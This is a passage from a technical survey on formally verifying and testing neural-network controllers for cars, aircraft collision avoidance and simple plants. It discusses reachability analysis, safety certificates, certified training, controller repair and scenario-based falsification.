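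Tran and colleagues also searched for the highest safe starting speed at each distance over 50 steps. They could prove safety up to 26 metres per second for starts 90 to 100 metres away, 15 for starts 50 to 60 metres away, and 4 for starts 10 to 20 metres away. By their estimate, a car braking fully from speed v needs v²/25 metres to stop, so a car travelling at 15 metres per second could stop within 10 metres. The network may brake too gently at short range because its training runs always began about 100 metres away. The proven speeds may also be lower than the true limits, because the search stopped at the first speed it could not prove safe.

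A cruise-control study in the same paper shows how hard it can be to tell a bad controller from a loose bound. Tran and colleagues tested whether a car keeps a safe distance during the five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake, using a plant with six state variables. They compared four networks and divided the starting position of the car ahead into ten ranges between 90 and 110 metres. They proved that a network with five layers of 20 ReLUs was safe in all ten ranges, which took about five minutes per range. A network with ten such layers took up to 64 minutes per range, and the result was "uncertain" in five ranges. Random simulations found no failures in any of the networks for starting positions from 70 to 110 metres, but found some between 65 and 70. The ten-layer network was probably safe in the uncertain ranges too, but its extra layers had loosened the bounds.

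### Two aircraft and millions of boxes

Under aviation standards, developers analyse an aircraft system with fault trees and break its requirements down into a full specification for each item. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, argue that this process fails for a neural-network controller, partly because example data are not a full specification, as an earlier section explained. They add that even a full specification would not be enough, because training does not guarantee that the network meets it. An attempt to prove that the network behaves exactly as expected may therefore fail because the network does not behave that way.

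They propose to skip the item level and prove that the whole system is safe. Such a proof would address the blank fault-tree entry for a wrong command from the network. The rest of the tree is still needed, including failure rates for broken sensors and processors.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, had already tried such a proof on VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. Sydney Katz and colleagues later studied a similar system. VerticalCAS has nine networks, each with 100 ReLUs. In the model, the other aircraft flies level, so the networks do not receive its vertical speed.

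As in the later study, the method divides the state space into boxes, here 3.65 million, and a verifier (Reluplex) lists every advisory that the network could issue in each. This step took 175 hours of processor time, but each network needs it only once. The method represents the reachable set as a list of boxes. To get the list for the next second, the program takes every box on the current list, applies each possible advisory with the whole range of accelerations the pilot might use, and adds every box that the aircraft could enter.

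The analysis started 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, with relative altitudes of up to 3,000 feet and vertical speeds of up to 2,500 feet per minute in either direction. It proved that the aircraft would be at least 100 feet apart vertically at the end of the 40 seconds. The list of advisories came from a verifier rather than from sampling, which can miss actions. In a smaller test with 341,523 boxes, Julian and Kochenderfer tried 100 random points in every box and still missed one action that the network could take.

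Clavière and colleagues studied five of the turn-advising ACAS Xu networks from the previous section, the ones for aircraft at the same altitude. In their model, the controlled aircraft flies at 700 feet per second. The other aircraft appears 8,000 feet away and flies straight at 600 feet per second. They count coming within 500 feet as a collision. Every second, the controller measures the state and chooses an advisory, which takes effect one second later.

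A program that checks the state only once a second could miss a collision. Two aircraft flying head-on at these speeds approach each other at 1,300 feet per second, so one of them crosses the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in about 0.77 seconds. Clavière and colleagues criticise another analysis of ACAS Xu, also by Julian and Kochenderfer, for checking only separate instants. Their own program uses validated simulation, which encloses every solution of the plant's equations over a whole time interval and allows for numerical error. The program does this for ten short intervals in every second.

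To keep the link between state and command, the program stores pairs, each a box of states and the advisory in force there. If the network could issue three different advisories from one box, the next step begins with three pairs. The number of pairs could grow without limit, so whenever there are more than five, the program merges the two closest boxes that have the same advisory.

The starting positions lie on a circle around the aircraft. Clavière and colleagues cut this circle into 629 arcs and the possible headings into narrow ranges, which gave 198,764 starting boxes. When the analysis failed for a box, they cut it into eight and tried again, up to twice. The calculation covered encounters of up to 20 seconds and took about 12 days on a computer with 24 cores. It proved 90.3% of the starting states safe.

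This percentage gives every starting box the same weight, while real encounters may be concentrated in a few of them, so it isn't a probability of safety. Nor did the analysis show that any of the remaining 9.7% lead to collisions, since an overlap may come from loose bounds. The analysis proved only about 75% of starts safe when the other aircraft approached from ahead on the left or right, compared with 85 to 100% elsewhere. Developers could use a map of the unproved regions to choose new training data, or to switch to a more conservative controller whenever an encounter begins in one.

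### Working backwards from the unsafe set

Forward analysis calculates which states can be reached from a set of starting states. Backward analysis begins with the unsafe set and calculates which states lead into it. For the faulty cart, the states that lead off the track in one step are those between about 0.7036 and 0.7064, and those beyond 4 on either side, which are already off the track. The states that lead off it in two steps are those between about 1.4072 and 1.4128, and those in two intervals near 0.7024 and 0.7076, each about three millionths wide. Backward analysis thus identifies the dangerous starting states, while a forward analysis of all starts in [-1, 1] would show only that some of them lead off the track.

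Suppose that disturbances such as gusts move the fault-free cart by up to 0.1 at each step, and the goal is to bring it within 0.2 of the middle. From 0.5 it lands somewhere between 0.15 and 0.35, so it may reach the goal in one step but is not certain to. It may do so from any state within 0.6 of the middle, but is certain to only from those within 0.2. To prove that a loop avoids an unsafe set, a program needs to find every state that may lead there, and it can safely include extra states. It can safely omit states when proving that a loop reaches a goal, but every state it includes must be certain to lead there.

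Backward analysis is harder because a network can't simply be run in reverse. A ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so many states can produce the same command. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) start with a box that contains the whole operating range. They enclose the plant's equations and the network in a mixed-integer program and calculate how far the dangerous states can extend in each direction. This gives a smaller box. The enclosures fit more tightly inside it, and they repeat the process until the box stops shrinking noticeably. On an aircraft-attitude problem, the final box had less than 1/2,900 of the volume of the one produced by an earlier method.

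Their program, FaBRIC, analyses most of the time steps forwards and the last few backwards. If the forward set avoids the unsafe states at every step, and also avoids the states that may reach them in the remaining steps, the loop is safe. Akinwande and colleagues tried it on three problems from ARCH-COMP, with newly trained networks of different sizes. For the largest networks, the run times were:

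| Plant | State variables | Time steps | Forward analysis only | FaBRIC, avoiding unsafe states | FaBRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuated cart | 4 | 20 | 3.3 s | 8.9 s | 16.7 s |
| Simplified car | 4 | 50 | 2,928 s | 409 s | 385 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 10 | 7,223 s | 4,182 s | 10,659 s |

One forward run answers both questions, so a fair comparison uses the sum of the last two columns. On that basis, FaBRIC was 3.7 times as fast for the car but took twice as long for the aircraft.

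The number of state variables does not predict run time well. Tran and colleagues needed about five minutes for 50 steps of a cruise-control problem with six variables, while the aircraft problem took two hours for ten steps. Much of the difference comes from the choice of method. Akinwande and colleagues put several time steps into one optimisation problem, which keeps the links between steps but takes far longer to solve than passing a simple shape from one step to the next. All of these plants are small, and none of the controllers takes camera images as input.

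### When the plant equations are wrong

A proof based on the wrong plant equations may be useless for judging the real machine. This is a serious objection because every plant model simplifies. Engineers can partly address it by including uncertainty in the model and proving safety for every plant within a stated range.

For the cart, suppose each command moves it k times as far as intended, where k is unknown and may change from step to step. The closed loop becomes

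x(t+1) = (1 - 0.5k) x(t)

For any k between 0 and 4, the factor in brackets lies between -1 and 1, so the cart never moves further from the middle. The proof therefore covers worn motors, weak batteries and a motor up to four times as strong as the original. It does not cover the replacement motor from an earlier section, which moved the cart five times as far and sent it off the track. Maintenance staff can check a condition like this before they fit a new part.

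The same approach works for outside forces. If gusts move the cart by up to w at each step, its distance from the middle never exceeds the larger of 1 and 2w, so the loop is safe for any w up to 1.

Julian and Kochenderfer used their method to find how much error a proof could tolerate. In the VerticalCAS model, a pilot who follows a new advisory accelerates at no more than one third of g. When they allowed up to half of g, the reachable set overlapped the collision zone and the proof failed. It also failed when they allowed the pilot to respond up to three seconds late. With that delay, a collision might happen if a pilot just below the other aircraft is advised to descend but keeps climbing and rises above the other aircraft. The system then advises a climb, just as the pilot begins to follow the old advisory and descends. This can repeat until the aircraft meet. Adding a simple rule outside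 the network, which discourages the system from reversing its advice more than once, restored the proof.

They also measured how much more disturbance the control loop could withstand than they could prove safe. Their test was a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They disturbed the car's driving force and proved that it always got out if the disturbance was no more than a quarter of full force. In simulations with the worst possible disturbance, the car still got out at up to nearly half of full force, so the proof was quite conservative. Random disturbances had no effect in simulation at any level because they cancelled out over time, so those simulations alone would have revealed nothing about the car's real limits.

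Part of the objection remains, because somebody has to choose the ranges and no calculation can show that the real plant stays within them. Tran and colleagues compared their braking model with CARLA from the same starting states, and the two agreed well. But CARLA is itself a model, so the evidence for a real car would have to come from test drives on wet roads, with worn tyres and heavy loads. Measuring how hard a car brakes is a familiar engineering problem, and much easier than finding every situation in which a network might give a wrong command.

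### When the sensors are wrong

In operation, the network acts on measurements, which may differ from the true state, but in both Tran's and Clavière's models it receives the exact state. Clavière and colleagues note that the real ACAS Xu calculates its inputs from a transponder, radar, cameras and other sensors, all of which have errors.

An analysis can allow for bounded errors by giving the network a slightly larger set than the plant. If the cart's sensor is accurate to within 0.01, a cart in [0.69, 0.70] may produce any reading in [0.68, 0.71]. The program calculates the commands for the wider interval but applies them to the narrower one. In a star set, the reading becomes α + 0.01β, where β is a new variable between -1 and 1 that represents the sensor error. For the faulty cart, the wider interval includes the spike, so the analysis would reveal the danger even though no true state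 in the set lies on the spike.

A good controller can tolerate large sensor errors. If the fault-free cart's reading is wrong by s, the next state is 0.5x - 0.5s, so only half of the error carries into the next state. The loop stays safe for errors of up to 2 in either direction, the distance from the middle to the edge. Larger plants may tolerate less error. Allowing for sensor errors also widens the input sets, which loosens the bounds, so the ACAS Xu analysis would probably have proved fewer than 90.3% of its starts safe if it had included them.

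This reply fails when a sensor error has no sensible bound. The braking analysis begins when the perception system detects the stationary vehicle. If the system never detects it, the car doesn't brake, and the proof about the braking network is irrelevant. A missed vehicle is a systematic failure of a different component, usually another neural network, and analysing that failure again raises all the difficulties of specifying what a camera image contains. Reachability analysis is therefore most convincing for controllers whose inputs come from simple instruments with known accuracy.

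### Why no program can settle every case

All the studies above cover a fixed number of steps. Without such a limit, no program can determine for every closed loop whether it ever becomes unsafe. Schilling and Zimmermann's *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* proves this even for a plant that only turns the network's command into the next state.

Their proof builds a simple computer out of the closed loop, with two counters that hold whole numbers and a program of numbered lines. Each line adds one to or subtracts one from a counter, jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops the machine. Such a machine can carry out any calculation an ordinary computer can. Computer scientists have long known that no method can determine, for every program, whether the machine eventually stops.

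The network has three inputs, the current line number p and the two counters, and it outputs their next values. To carry out the instruction on line 3, it first has to detect that p is 3. For whole numbers, a few ReLUs can do this:

ReLU(ReLU(p - 2) - 2 ReLU(p - 3))

This gives 1 when p is 3 and 0 for every other line. If line 3 adds one to a counter, the network adds this result to the counter and to the line number. Similar groups of ReLUs carry out the other instructions, and each time step of the loop executes one line of the program. If the unsafe set is all states whose line number is that of the stop instruction, the loop becomes unsafe exactly when the program stops. A method that could decide whether any closed loop is safe could therefore also decide whether any program stops. The network needs only six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and the loop has a single starting state.

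Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues had reached a similar result in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2020) by a different method, storing the machine's memory in the digits of two real numbers. Both proofs need numbers of unlimited size or precision, which no real controller has. The practical lesson is only that nobody should expect a general-purpose tool to always give an answer about behaviour over unlimited time.

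For some plants, a program that checks one step, then two, then three, and so on will still eventually find a failure if one exists, but it will run forever if the loop is safe. Schilling and Zimmermann show that this method works for plants that switch between several sets of linear equations.

An exact answer is always possible in principle when the number of steps is fixed and the plant is made of linear pieces. Akintunde and colleagues proved that such safety questions are coNP-complete, about as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution. They tested an exact method on VerticalCAS, with a pilot who chooses one of three accelerations every second. For a small set of starting states, the method took 0.6 seconds to determine what could happen after one second of flight, 40 seconds for four seconds of flight, and 13 minutes for six, when there were 729 possible sequences of accelerations.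 Failures were often much quicker to find, because the search could stop at the first one. The answer is exact only for a pilot with three choices. Julian and Kochenderfer covered the whole range of accelerations, but with looser bounds.

Clavière and colleagues note that reachability for nonlinear plants in continuous time is undecidable even with a time limit. Programs for such plants therefore over-approximate the reachable states and sometimes return no answer.

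Reachability analysis can still prove a particular loop safe for unlimited time. After one step, the fault-free cart is in [-0.5, 0.5], which lies inside its starting set of [-1, 1]. Every later step therefore also starts inside [-1, 1], so the cart can never leave that set, and analysing one step is enough to prove the loop safe. The safety certificates in the next section generalise this argument to plants whose first reachable set does not fit inside the starting set.

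## Safety certificates and controllers trained to be verifiable

The proof that the fault-free cart stays safe for unlimited time relied on a lucky fact: one step takes its starting set, [-1, 1], into itself. Many safe loops start from a set without this property. Suppose an old gust is still pushing the cart. The push p adds to the cart's position and halves at every step:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + p(t)

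p(t+1) = 0.5p(t)

If x and p both start in [-1, 1], the cart can move from 1 to 1.5, which is outside the starting set. A certificate can still prove this loop safe. It is a function that gives every state a number, chosen so that the number cannot rise in a single step from any state. The number therefore cannot rise over any number of steps, so nobody has to calculate the later ones.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

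A Lyapunov function V measures how far the loop is from the state where it should settle. If that state is 0, V has to meet three conditions:

- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 for every other x.
- V(next state) < V(x) for every x other than 0.

For a loop with continuous equations, these conditions prove that the state approaches 0. The function V(x) = x² meets them for the fault-free cart. At each step, the state goes from x to 0.5x, so V falls from x² to 0.25x². A cart that starts within 1 of the middle has V ≤ 1, and since V never rises, the cart stays within 1 of the middle.

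The same function, V, fails for the faulty cart because it jumps from about 0.5 to 11.2 when the cart starts at x = 0.705. But the spike has no effect within 0.7 of the middle, and V still falls from every position there except the middle itself. This proves that every start in [-0.7, 0.7] is safe for unlimited time.

A barrier function B separates the states the loop can reach from the unsafe ones. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a common form, in which B is at least 0 at every starting state and below 0 at every unsafe state, and the loop cannot go from a state with B ≥ 0 to one with B < 0. This proves that the loop never becomes unsafe, but not that it settles. If gusts move the fault-free cart by up to 1 at each step, it never settles, so it has no Lyapunov function. B(x) = 4 - x² still works as a barrier function, because a cart within 2 of the middle is at most 0.5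 × 2 + 1 = 2 from the middle after the next step.

### Proposing, checking and correcting a certificate

There is no general method for finding a certificate. Usually, one program proposes a candidate and a verifier checks whether it meets the required conditions throughout a region of states. If the verifier finds a state that violates a condition, the first program uses this counterexample to improve the candidate.

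For the pushed cart, a natural first guess is V = x² + p². It fails at x = 0, p = 1, where the push moves the cart and V rises from 1 to 1.25. The push needs more weight, so the next candidate is V = x² + 2p². At the same state, this falls from 2 to 1.5. A little algebra shows that it falls everywhere:

V(now) - V(next) = 0.5(p - x)² + 0.25x²

Squares are never negative, and these two are both zero only when x and p are zero. V is at most 3 at the start, so x² never exceeds 3 and the cart stays within about 1.73 of the middle, short of the edge at 2.

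For harder plants, researchers often use a second neural network as the certificate. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) trained controllers with 177 parameters to balance a pendulum upright and to steer a vehicle along a circular path. Each plant had two state variables. The controller first learned to imitate a standard linear controller. The certificate then learned to fit that controller, and finally the two trained together while a search kept adding states where the certificate's value, V, failed to fall. A verifier then divided the region into cells and calculated an upper bound on the change in V for each cell. If it could not show that V fell in every cell, training resumed with the new counterexamples.

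Ledesma Martin and Pauli tried six kinds of certificate, with five runs of each on each plant and a limit of 15 minutes per run. Of the 60 runs, 59 ended in a proof. The kinds differed much more in how many starting states they covered. Near the edge of the checked region, the state can leave the region even though V decreases, and nobody has checked what happens outside. The proof therefore covers only a set of the form V < c that fits inside the region. They enlarged this set by checking one ring after another around the original region until a check failed. The table gives the average area of the final set for three of the six kinds. The two plants have different units, so the areas are comparable only within a column.

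| Certificate | Pendulum | Path following |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic formula | 324 | 56 |
| Ordinary network | 194 | 16 |
| PLNet | 821 | 24 |

A PLNet is a network built so that V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, which leaves only the third condition to verify. On the pendulum, it passed verification on the first attempt in all five runs, while ordinary networks needed about five attempts on average. But on the path-following problem, the quadratic formula, which is not a network, covered more than twice the area that the PLNet did.

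These plants are easy to control. The pendulum's motor can exert about eight times gravity's maximum torque. The equations also advance in steps of 0.05 seconds, so the proof concerns an approximation of a real pendulum. The verifier skips a small neighbourhood of the target state because the decrease in V shrinks to zero there, and the verifier can't confirm it with even slightly loose bounds. A spike like the faulty cart's could lie inside that neighbourhood, so the neighbourhood needs a separate argument. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) provides one by bounding how sharply the loop's equations can curve near the target, which requires smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs.

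### Certificates that algebra can prove

The formula with two squares for the pushed cart is a small sum-of-squares proof. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, apply the same idea to neural-network controllers. A ReLU with input z and output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y - z) = 0

The last condition forces y to equal 0 or z, so these polynomials describe the ReLU exactly. If the plant's equations are also polynomials, then polynomials describe the whole loop. An optimisation program then searches simultaneously for the coefficients of V and an algebraic proof that V decreases.

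Such a proof can cover every possible state at once, without dividing the states into cells or skipping a neighbourhood. But the method requires polynomial equations, which few real plants follow exactly. Polynomials also can't exactly describe some common activation functions, such as the S-shaped tanh. They can only enclose them, so V has to fall even for commands the network never gives. Detailleur and colleagues offer a substitute for tanh that polynomials describe exactly, but the network has to use it. They also note that deciding whether a loop settles is NP-hard in general, even when the network has a single unit, so the method is not always fast.

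Rounding is another weakness, because the optimisation program works with approximate numbers. Cao and colleagues ran five existing tools, which together could handle 51 test systems, and rechecked the resulting certificates under exact conditions. Of the 19 systems the tools had certified by their own standards, 11 passed the recheck. Four of the eight failures came from a tool that uses sum-of-squares proofs. In the other four, a solver had settled only a slightly weakened version of the question.

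Cao and colleagues' own program has a language model propose certificates as formulas. It proves each condition with an SMT solver or with Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step. It certified 40 of the same 51 systems, and 81 of 105 in a larger collection. Solvers alone could confirm 59 of the 81, and the other 22 needed Lean. A condition proved in Lean does not depend on a complicated solver, but only 43 of the 296 conditions behind the 81 certificates were proved that way. The controllers in these tests were also short formulas. A Lean proof about a neural-network controller would take much more work, because it would have to deal with all of the network's ReLUs.

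### When no certificate turns up

A failed search is only weak evidence that the controller is unsafe. The candidate x² + p² failed for the pushed cart, even though the cart is safe. A search can fail on a safe controller because the bounds are too loose, the time limit is too short, or the program searched a family of functions that doesn't contain the right one.

*On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) discusses a striking example of the last problem. Two variables change continuously, at the rates

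rate of x = -x + xy

rate of y = -y

The function log(1 + x²) + y² proves that this system settles from every starting state, but no polynomial or ratio of polynomials can. They fail because x can grow enormously before it shrinks. From x = 1 and y = 10, x climbs to about 810 and then falls toward zero.

The difficulty often disappears in real machines because their operating range is limited. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) cites a proof that polynomial Lyapunov functions exist on bounded sets if the system's equations are polynomials and small deviations die away exponentially. If deviations die away more slowly, even a small range may not help. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) describes a system with two variables and cubic equations that always settles to its target state but has no polynomial Lyapunov function,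 even close to that state.

An engineer can simulate the loop from the states where the proof failed. The controller is unsafe if any run reaches an unsafe state, but it may still be unsafe if none does.

### Rewarding provable bounds during training

Engineers can also make the proof easier by changing the controller. Training on counterexamples makes V fall at particular states, but the verifier's bounds around those states may remain too loose to prove anything. Certified training, which Li and colleagues describe in their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, includes the bounds in the training goal. The verifier calculates the bounds from the weights by ordinary arithmetic, so a computer can work out how a small change in each weight would affect them. Training then adjusts the weights to tighten the bounds. Where a bound stays too loose, the program splits that part of the region and continues with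 the pieces.

This could also remove faults that do not appear in the training data, such as the one in the faulty cart. Simple interval bounds for starts in [0.70, 0.71] allow commands of up to 9.65, mostly because of the weights of 1000. Penalizing that upper bound would push those weights down, even if no training example lay on the spike.

Li and colleagues report that, for a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions, certified training produced a model that took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

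*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) does the same with reachable sets over many time steps. Training penalises the total width of the sets as well as tracking errors. The sets can be huge early on, so training starts with one step and gradually adds more. Shen and Chou tested the method on a quadrotor and on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped object, using 1,000 random starting sets. The reachable sets became much tighter, and they report "only slight degradation" in performance.

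The benefit faded over longer periods. On quadrotor runs up to five times as long, the controller's calculated reachable sets grew without limit in 42% of cases, or 24% when the program split the starting sets. Shen and Chou also calculated reachable sets for six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables. The calculation took only 0.2 seconds for 100 time steps, but they did no certified training at that scale.

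### Repairs guided by failed proofs

Retraining a controller after a failed proof can introduce new faults anywhere. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) instead change only the commands that prevent the proof. Their controllers are trained with the usual gradient methods but round their inputs, which divides the state space into a finite number of cells with one command each. The verifier can therefore look up each cell's command instead of bounding it.

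Their program, ReachECO, calculates reachable sets forwards until one touches an unsafe state. It then tries other commands in the cell where the failure occurred. Sometimes no command helps, for example because a car is already going too fast to stop. The program then goes back one step and looks for a command that leaves a safe way to continue. Different failures may call for different commands in the same cell, so a solver finally looks for one set of commands that satisfies all the requirements. All nine controllers in the experiments ended with a proof of safety:

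| Task | Controllers | Time for repair and proof | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind another car | 5 | 19 seconds on average | about 13% of commands |
| Docking | 3 | 15 to 65 minutes | 0, 5 and 3,309 cells |
| Driving past two obstacles | 1 | 42 seconds | 39 cells |

The cruise-control proofs cover unlimited time. When Kresse and colleagues gave ReachECO advance information on the states from which a crash was unavoidable, it changed 8% of commands. Two retraining methods given the same information also led to proofs, but they changed 48% and 97% of commands.

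The docking controller that needed 3,309 changes, affecting less than 0.001% of its cells, had failed in about a quarter of simulated runs. The obstacle-avoiding car had passed all 1,000 of its simulated runs, yet the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. The simulated runs almost never visited some of the cells that ReachECO then changed. These cells may have contained a rare danger that the simulations missed, or the bounds may have been too loose. Kresse and colleagues could not tell which, but either way the repair affected few cells.

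### What verifiability costs

One objection to this approach is that a controller may become provable only by becoming smaller or more conservative. Excessive conservatism is a real risk when the specification covers only safety. For example, a controller that never moves the cart has a valid barrier function, but it has no Lyapunov function because the cart never approaches the middle. A specification that also requires the machine to reach its goal rules out such controllers.

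The docking task had such a requirement, and it offers the best available comparison of performance. A conventional network averaged a reward of 3.096, while the three repaired controllers averaged between 2.994 and 3.066, or 1 to 3% less. Individual runs varied by about as much. No tool in the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition had proved the docking benchmark safe from all of its starting states, and Kresse and colleagues used a larger starting set. A 3% loss seems reasonable in exchange for a safety proof over that larger set. In cruise control, the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after repair, but the original controllers were unsafe, so the increase is little evidence of how much reward a good controller would lose.

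The objection about size is harder to answer. A network with a few hundred weights may balance a pendulum as well as a larger one would. But none of these certificates or repairs covers a controller that reads camera images, a task on which a small network would probably perform much worse than a large one. Kresse and colleagues regard larger plants as the most important remaining challenge for their method. For such tasks, engineers may prefer to keep the large network and use a barrier function in a supervisor, a simpler component that overrides unsafe commands during operation.

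## Scenario testing and the search for failures

Certificates and repairs have so far worked only for small networks with few inputs. Testing has no such limit, because engineers only have to run the controller, in a simulator or on the real machine, without defining the set of all camera images or bounding the output of a million ReLUs. But a test normally shows only how the controller behaves in the case tested, so the value of testing depends on how engineers choose the cases and how closely any simulator matches the machine.

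### Three meanings of "exhaustive"

Engineers sometimes call a set of tests exhaustive. Ladkin gives an example from NASA, which in the early 2000s flew a modified F-15 with a neural network meant to let the pilot fly normally after the aircraft lost some control surfaces. In 2010, Nguyen and Jacklin wrote that the current approach was to verify such systems "over an exhaustive state space using the Monte Carlo simulation method". Monte Carlo simulation draws cases at random, and however many it draws from a continuous range, infinitely many others remain untested. The phrase makes more sense if "exhaustive" describes the range from which the cases are drawn, such as every speed and altitude at which the aircraft can fly.

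Testing can be exhaustive when the controller has a finite number of possible inputs. The faulty cart's network, for example, commands a violent push from starts near 0.705. If the cart's position sensor has eight bits, it can give only 256 readings, evenly spaced from -1 to 1, and the two on either side of the spike are 0.7020 and 0.7098. An engineer who runs the network on all 256 readings finds no bad command, which proves that the network never gives one with this sensor. If someone later fits a ten-bit sensor with 1,024 readings, one of them is 0.7048, and the cart can leave the track. Running all 1,024 cases would quickly reveal this, but with six such sensors there would again be far too many combinations to run.

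A grid replaces the continuous range with evenly spaced points. With a spacing of 0.01, it misses the cart's fault. The unsafe starts fill an interval about 0.0027 wide, so a grid is certain to hit it only if its points are at most that far apart, which requires about 740 points. For a controller with five inputs and a fault that narrow in each, the grid needs 740⁵, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, points, which would take seven years at a million simulations per second. The engineer would also have to know the fault's width beforehand to choose the spacing.

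Random sampling is not guaranteed to find the fault, and a thousand uniform tests miss it about 26% of the time. Unlike a grid, however, random sampling does not get worse merely because the controller has more inputs. Suppose a five-input controller fails whenever its first input is in the bad interval, whatever the other four are. A thousand random tests still have a 74% chance of finding the fault, while a grid of about a thousand points has only four values for each input and will almost certainly miss it. If the fault is narrow in all five inputs, both methods will almost certainly miss it, since each random test has only about a 4 in 10¹⁵ chance of hitting it.

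### When a grid amounts to a proof

As an earlier section showed, a passed test also covers nearby starting states if the next state changes at most L times as much as the starting state. Testing a grid of starting states with spacing h therefore proves the first step safe if every tested start leads to a next state more than Lh/2 from the unsafe states.

Passing every test is not enough to prove a controller safe. For the faulty cart, L is 1000.5. Suppose an engineer divides the range into pieces 0.003 wide and tests the middle of each, which takes about 670 tests. The cart passes every test, even though the unsafe interval lies between two of the tested starts, 0.7035 and 0.7065. Those starts lead to 1.852 and 1.853, only about 0.15 short of the edge at 2. The proof requires a margin of 1.5, so it fails, and the engineer can look for the failure where the margins are small.

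The limit L has to be calculated from the weights. An engineer who estimated it from 201 tests spaced 0.01 apart would get 0.5, because each tested start leads to exactly half its value. That limit is correct for the fault-free network, and with it a single test at x = 0 proves the first step safe from every start in [-1, 1]. For the faulty network, it is 2,000 times too low. Both networks give identical results in all 201 tests, so no analysis of those results could distinguish the networks.

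Longer runs need much finer grids, because the limits for successive steps multiply. Over two steps, the faulty cart's limit is about a million, so a proof would take about a thousand times as many tests as a one-step proof.

### Scenario catalogues and combinations of conditions

Most testers work from a catalogue of scenarios rather than covering the input range evenly. Each scenario describes a situation and how it develops, such as "another aircraft approaches from ahead and begins to descend". The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 suggests checking that the test data include every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis, cover reasonable variations of each, and are numerous and diverse enough. It also suggests checking that results stay stable across inputs that a person would regard as the same scenario. The faulty cart fails this last check. A person would describe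 starts of 0.70, 0.705 and 0.71 in the same words, but only the start at 0.705 sends the cart off the track. A catalogue with one test per description would probably miss this failure.

Conditions can also be dangerous only in combination. Suppose the cart's load may be light or heavy, its battery full or low, and its track dry or wet. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of values:

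| Test | Load | Battery | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | light | full | dry |
| 2 | light | low | wet |
| 3 | heavy | full | wet |
| 4 | heavy | low | dry |

Twenty such conditions have over a million combinations, but eight well-chosen tests can include every pair. TR 5469 suggests borrowing this technique, called combinatorial testing, from conventional software. It works well if most failures depend on one or two conditions, but a cart that fails only with a heavy load, a low battery and a wet track would pass all four tests.

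### Encounter models and importance sampling

A catalogue does not show how often each scenario occurs. Aviation has gone furthest towards measuring this. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), researchers used nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States to build encounter models, which describe how aircraft behave near each other. These models give the probability of each starting situation and of each change from one moment to the next. Testers can then generate as many realistic encounters as they want. For new types of aircraft with little data, designers have to rely on expert judgement.

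Even with such models, the result depends heavily on which encounters they generate. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports results for one version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system on three sets of simulated encounters. The estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.00017 on one set of nearly six million encounters, 0.00036 on another of 75 million, and 0.019 on a third of 100,000. On all three sets, ACAS X did better than TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace, but the improvement ranged from 17% to 54%. Comparing two systems on the same encounters is therefore more reliable than using either system's absolute figure.

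Rare failures make plain random sampling slow. Importance sampling draws more cases from the places where failures seem likely and gives each of those cases less weight. For the faulty cart, suppose all 100 tests start in [0.70, 0.71]. About 27 of them fail. Uniform sampling over [-1, 1] would pick a start in this interval only 0.5% of the time, so the estimated failure probability is 0.27 × 0.005 = 0.00135, which is correct. Uniform sampling would need about 27,000 tests to estimate it as precisely.

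The tester in this example already knew where the fault was. If all 100 tests had started in [0.80, 0.81], the estimate would have been zero. A careful tester therefore still draws some cases from the whole range. The cross-entropy method partly automates the choice of where to sample by running a batch of tests, moving the sampling towards those that came closest to failing, and repeating.

### Falsification

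Falsification is a directed search for a run in which the system violates its specification. Engineers can use it to find a failure, but not to measure how often failures occur. Most falsification programs score each run by its safety margin, called robustness, which is positive if the run meets the specification and negative if it does not.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in its first 20 seconds. A search program chooses how the throttle and brake vary over time. In one run, the throttle is released towards the end and the car reaches 119.6, a margin of 0.4. A pass/fail result would not show how close this was to the limit. Constant full throttle takes the car to 120.2, a failure with a margin of -0.2. The program looks for inputs that lower the margin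 until it drops below zero.

The search works poorly if the margin doesn't fall as the search approaches the fault. For the faulty cart, the margin is 2 minus the cart's greatest distance from the middle. From most starts, the cart is furthest out at the beginning. Among these starts, the margin is lowest near -1 and 1, so a search will move toward the ends of the range. The spike affects the margin only for starts between about 0.7024 and 0.7076. This interval is twice as wide as the unsafe one, and a search that lands in it can follow the margin to the failure, but it can land there only by luck.

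Developers compare falsification programs every year in ARCH-COMP, the friendly competition that also covers reachability tools. Each program gets ten runs per specification and up to 1,500 simulations per run. Two of the test systems have neural-network controllers. One network holds a levitating magnet at a target position that may change. The other, a recurrent network, controls a steam condenser whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds of a 35-second simulation.

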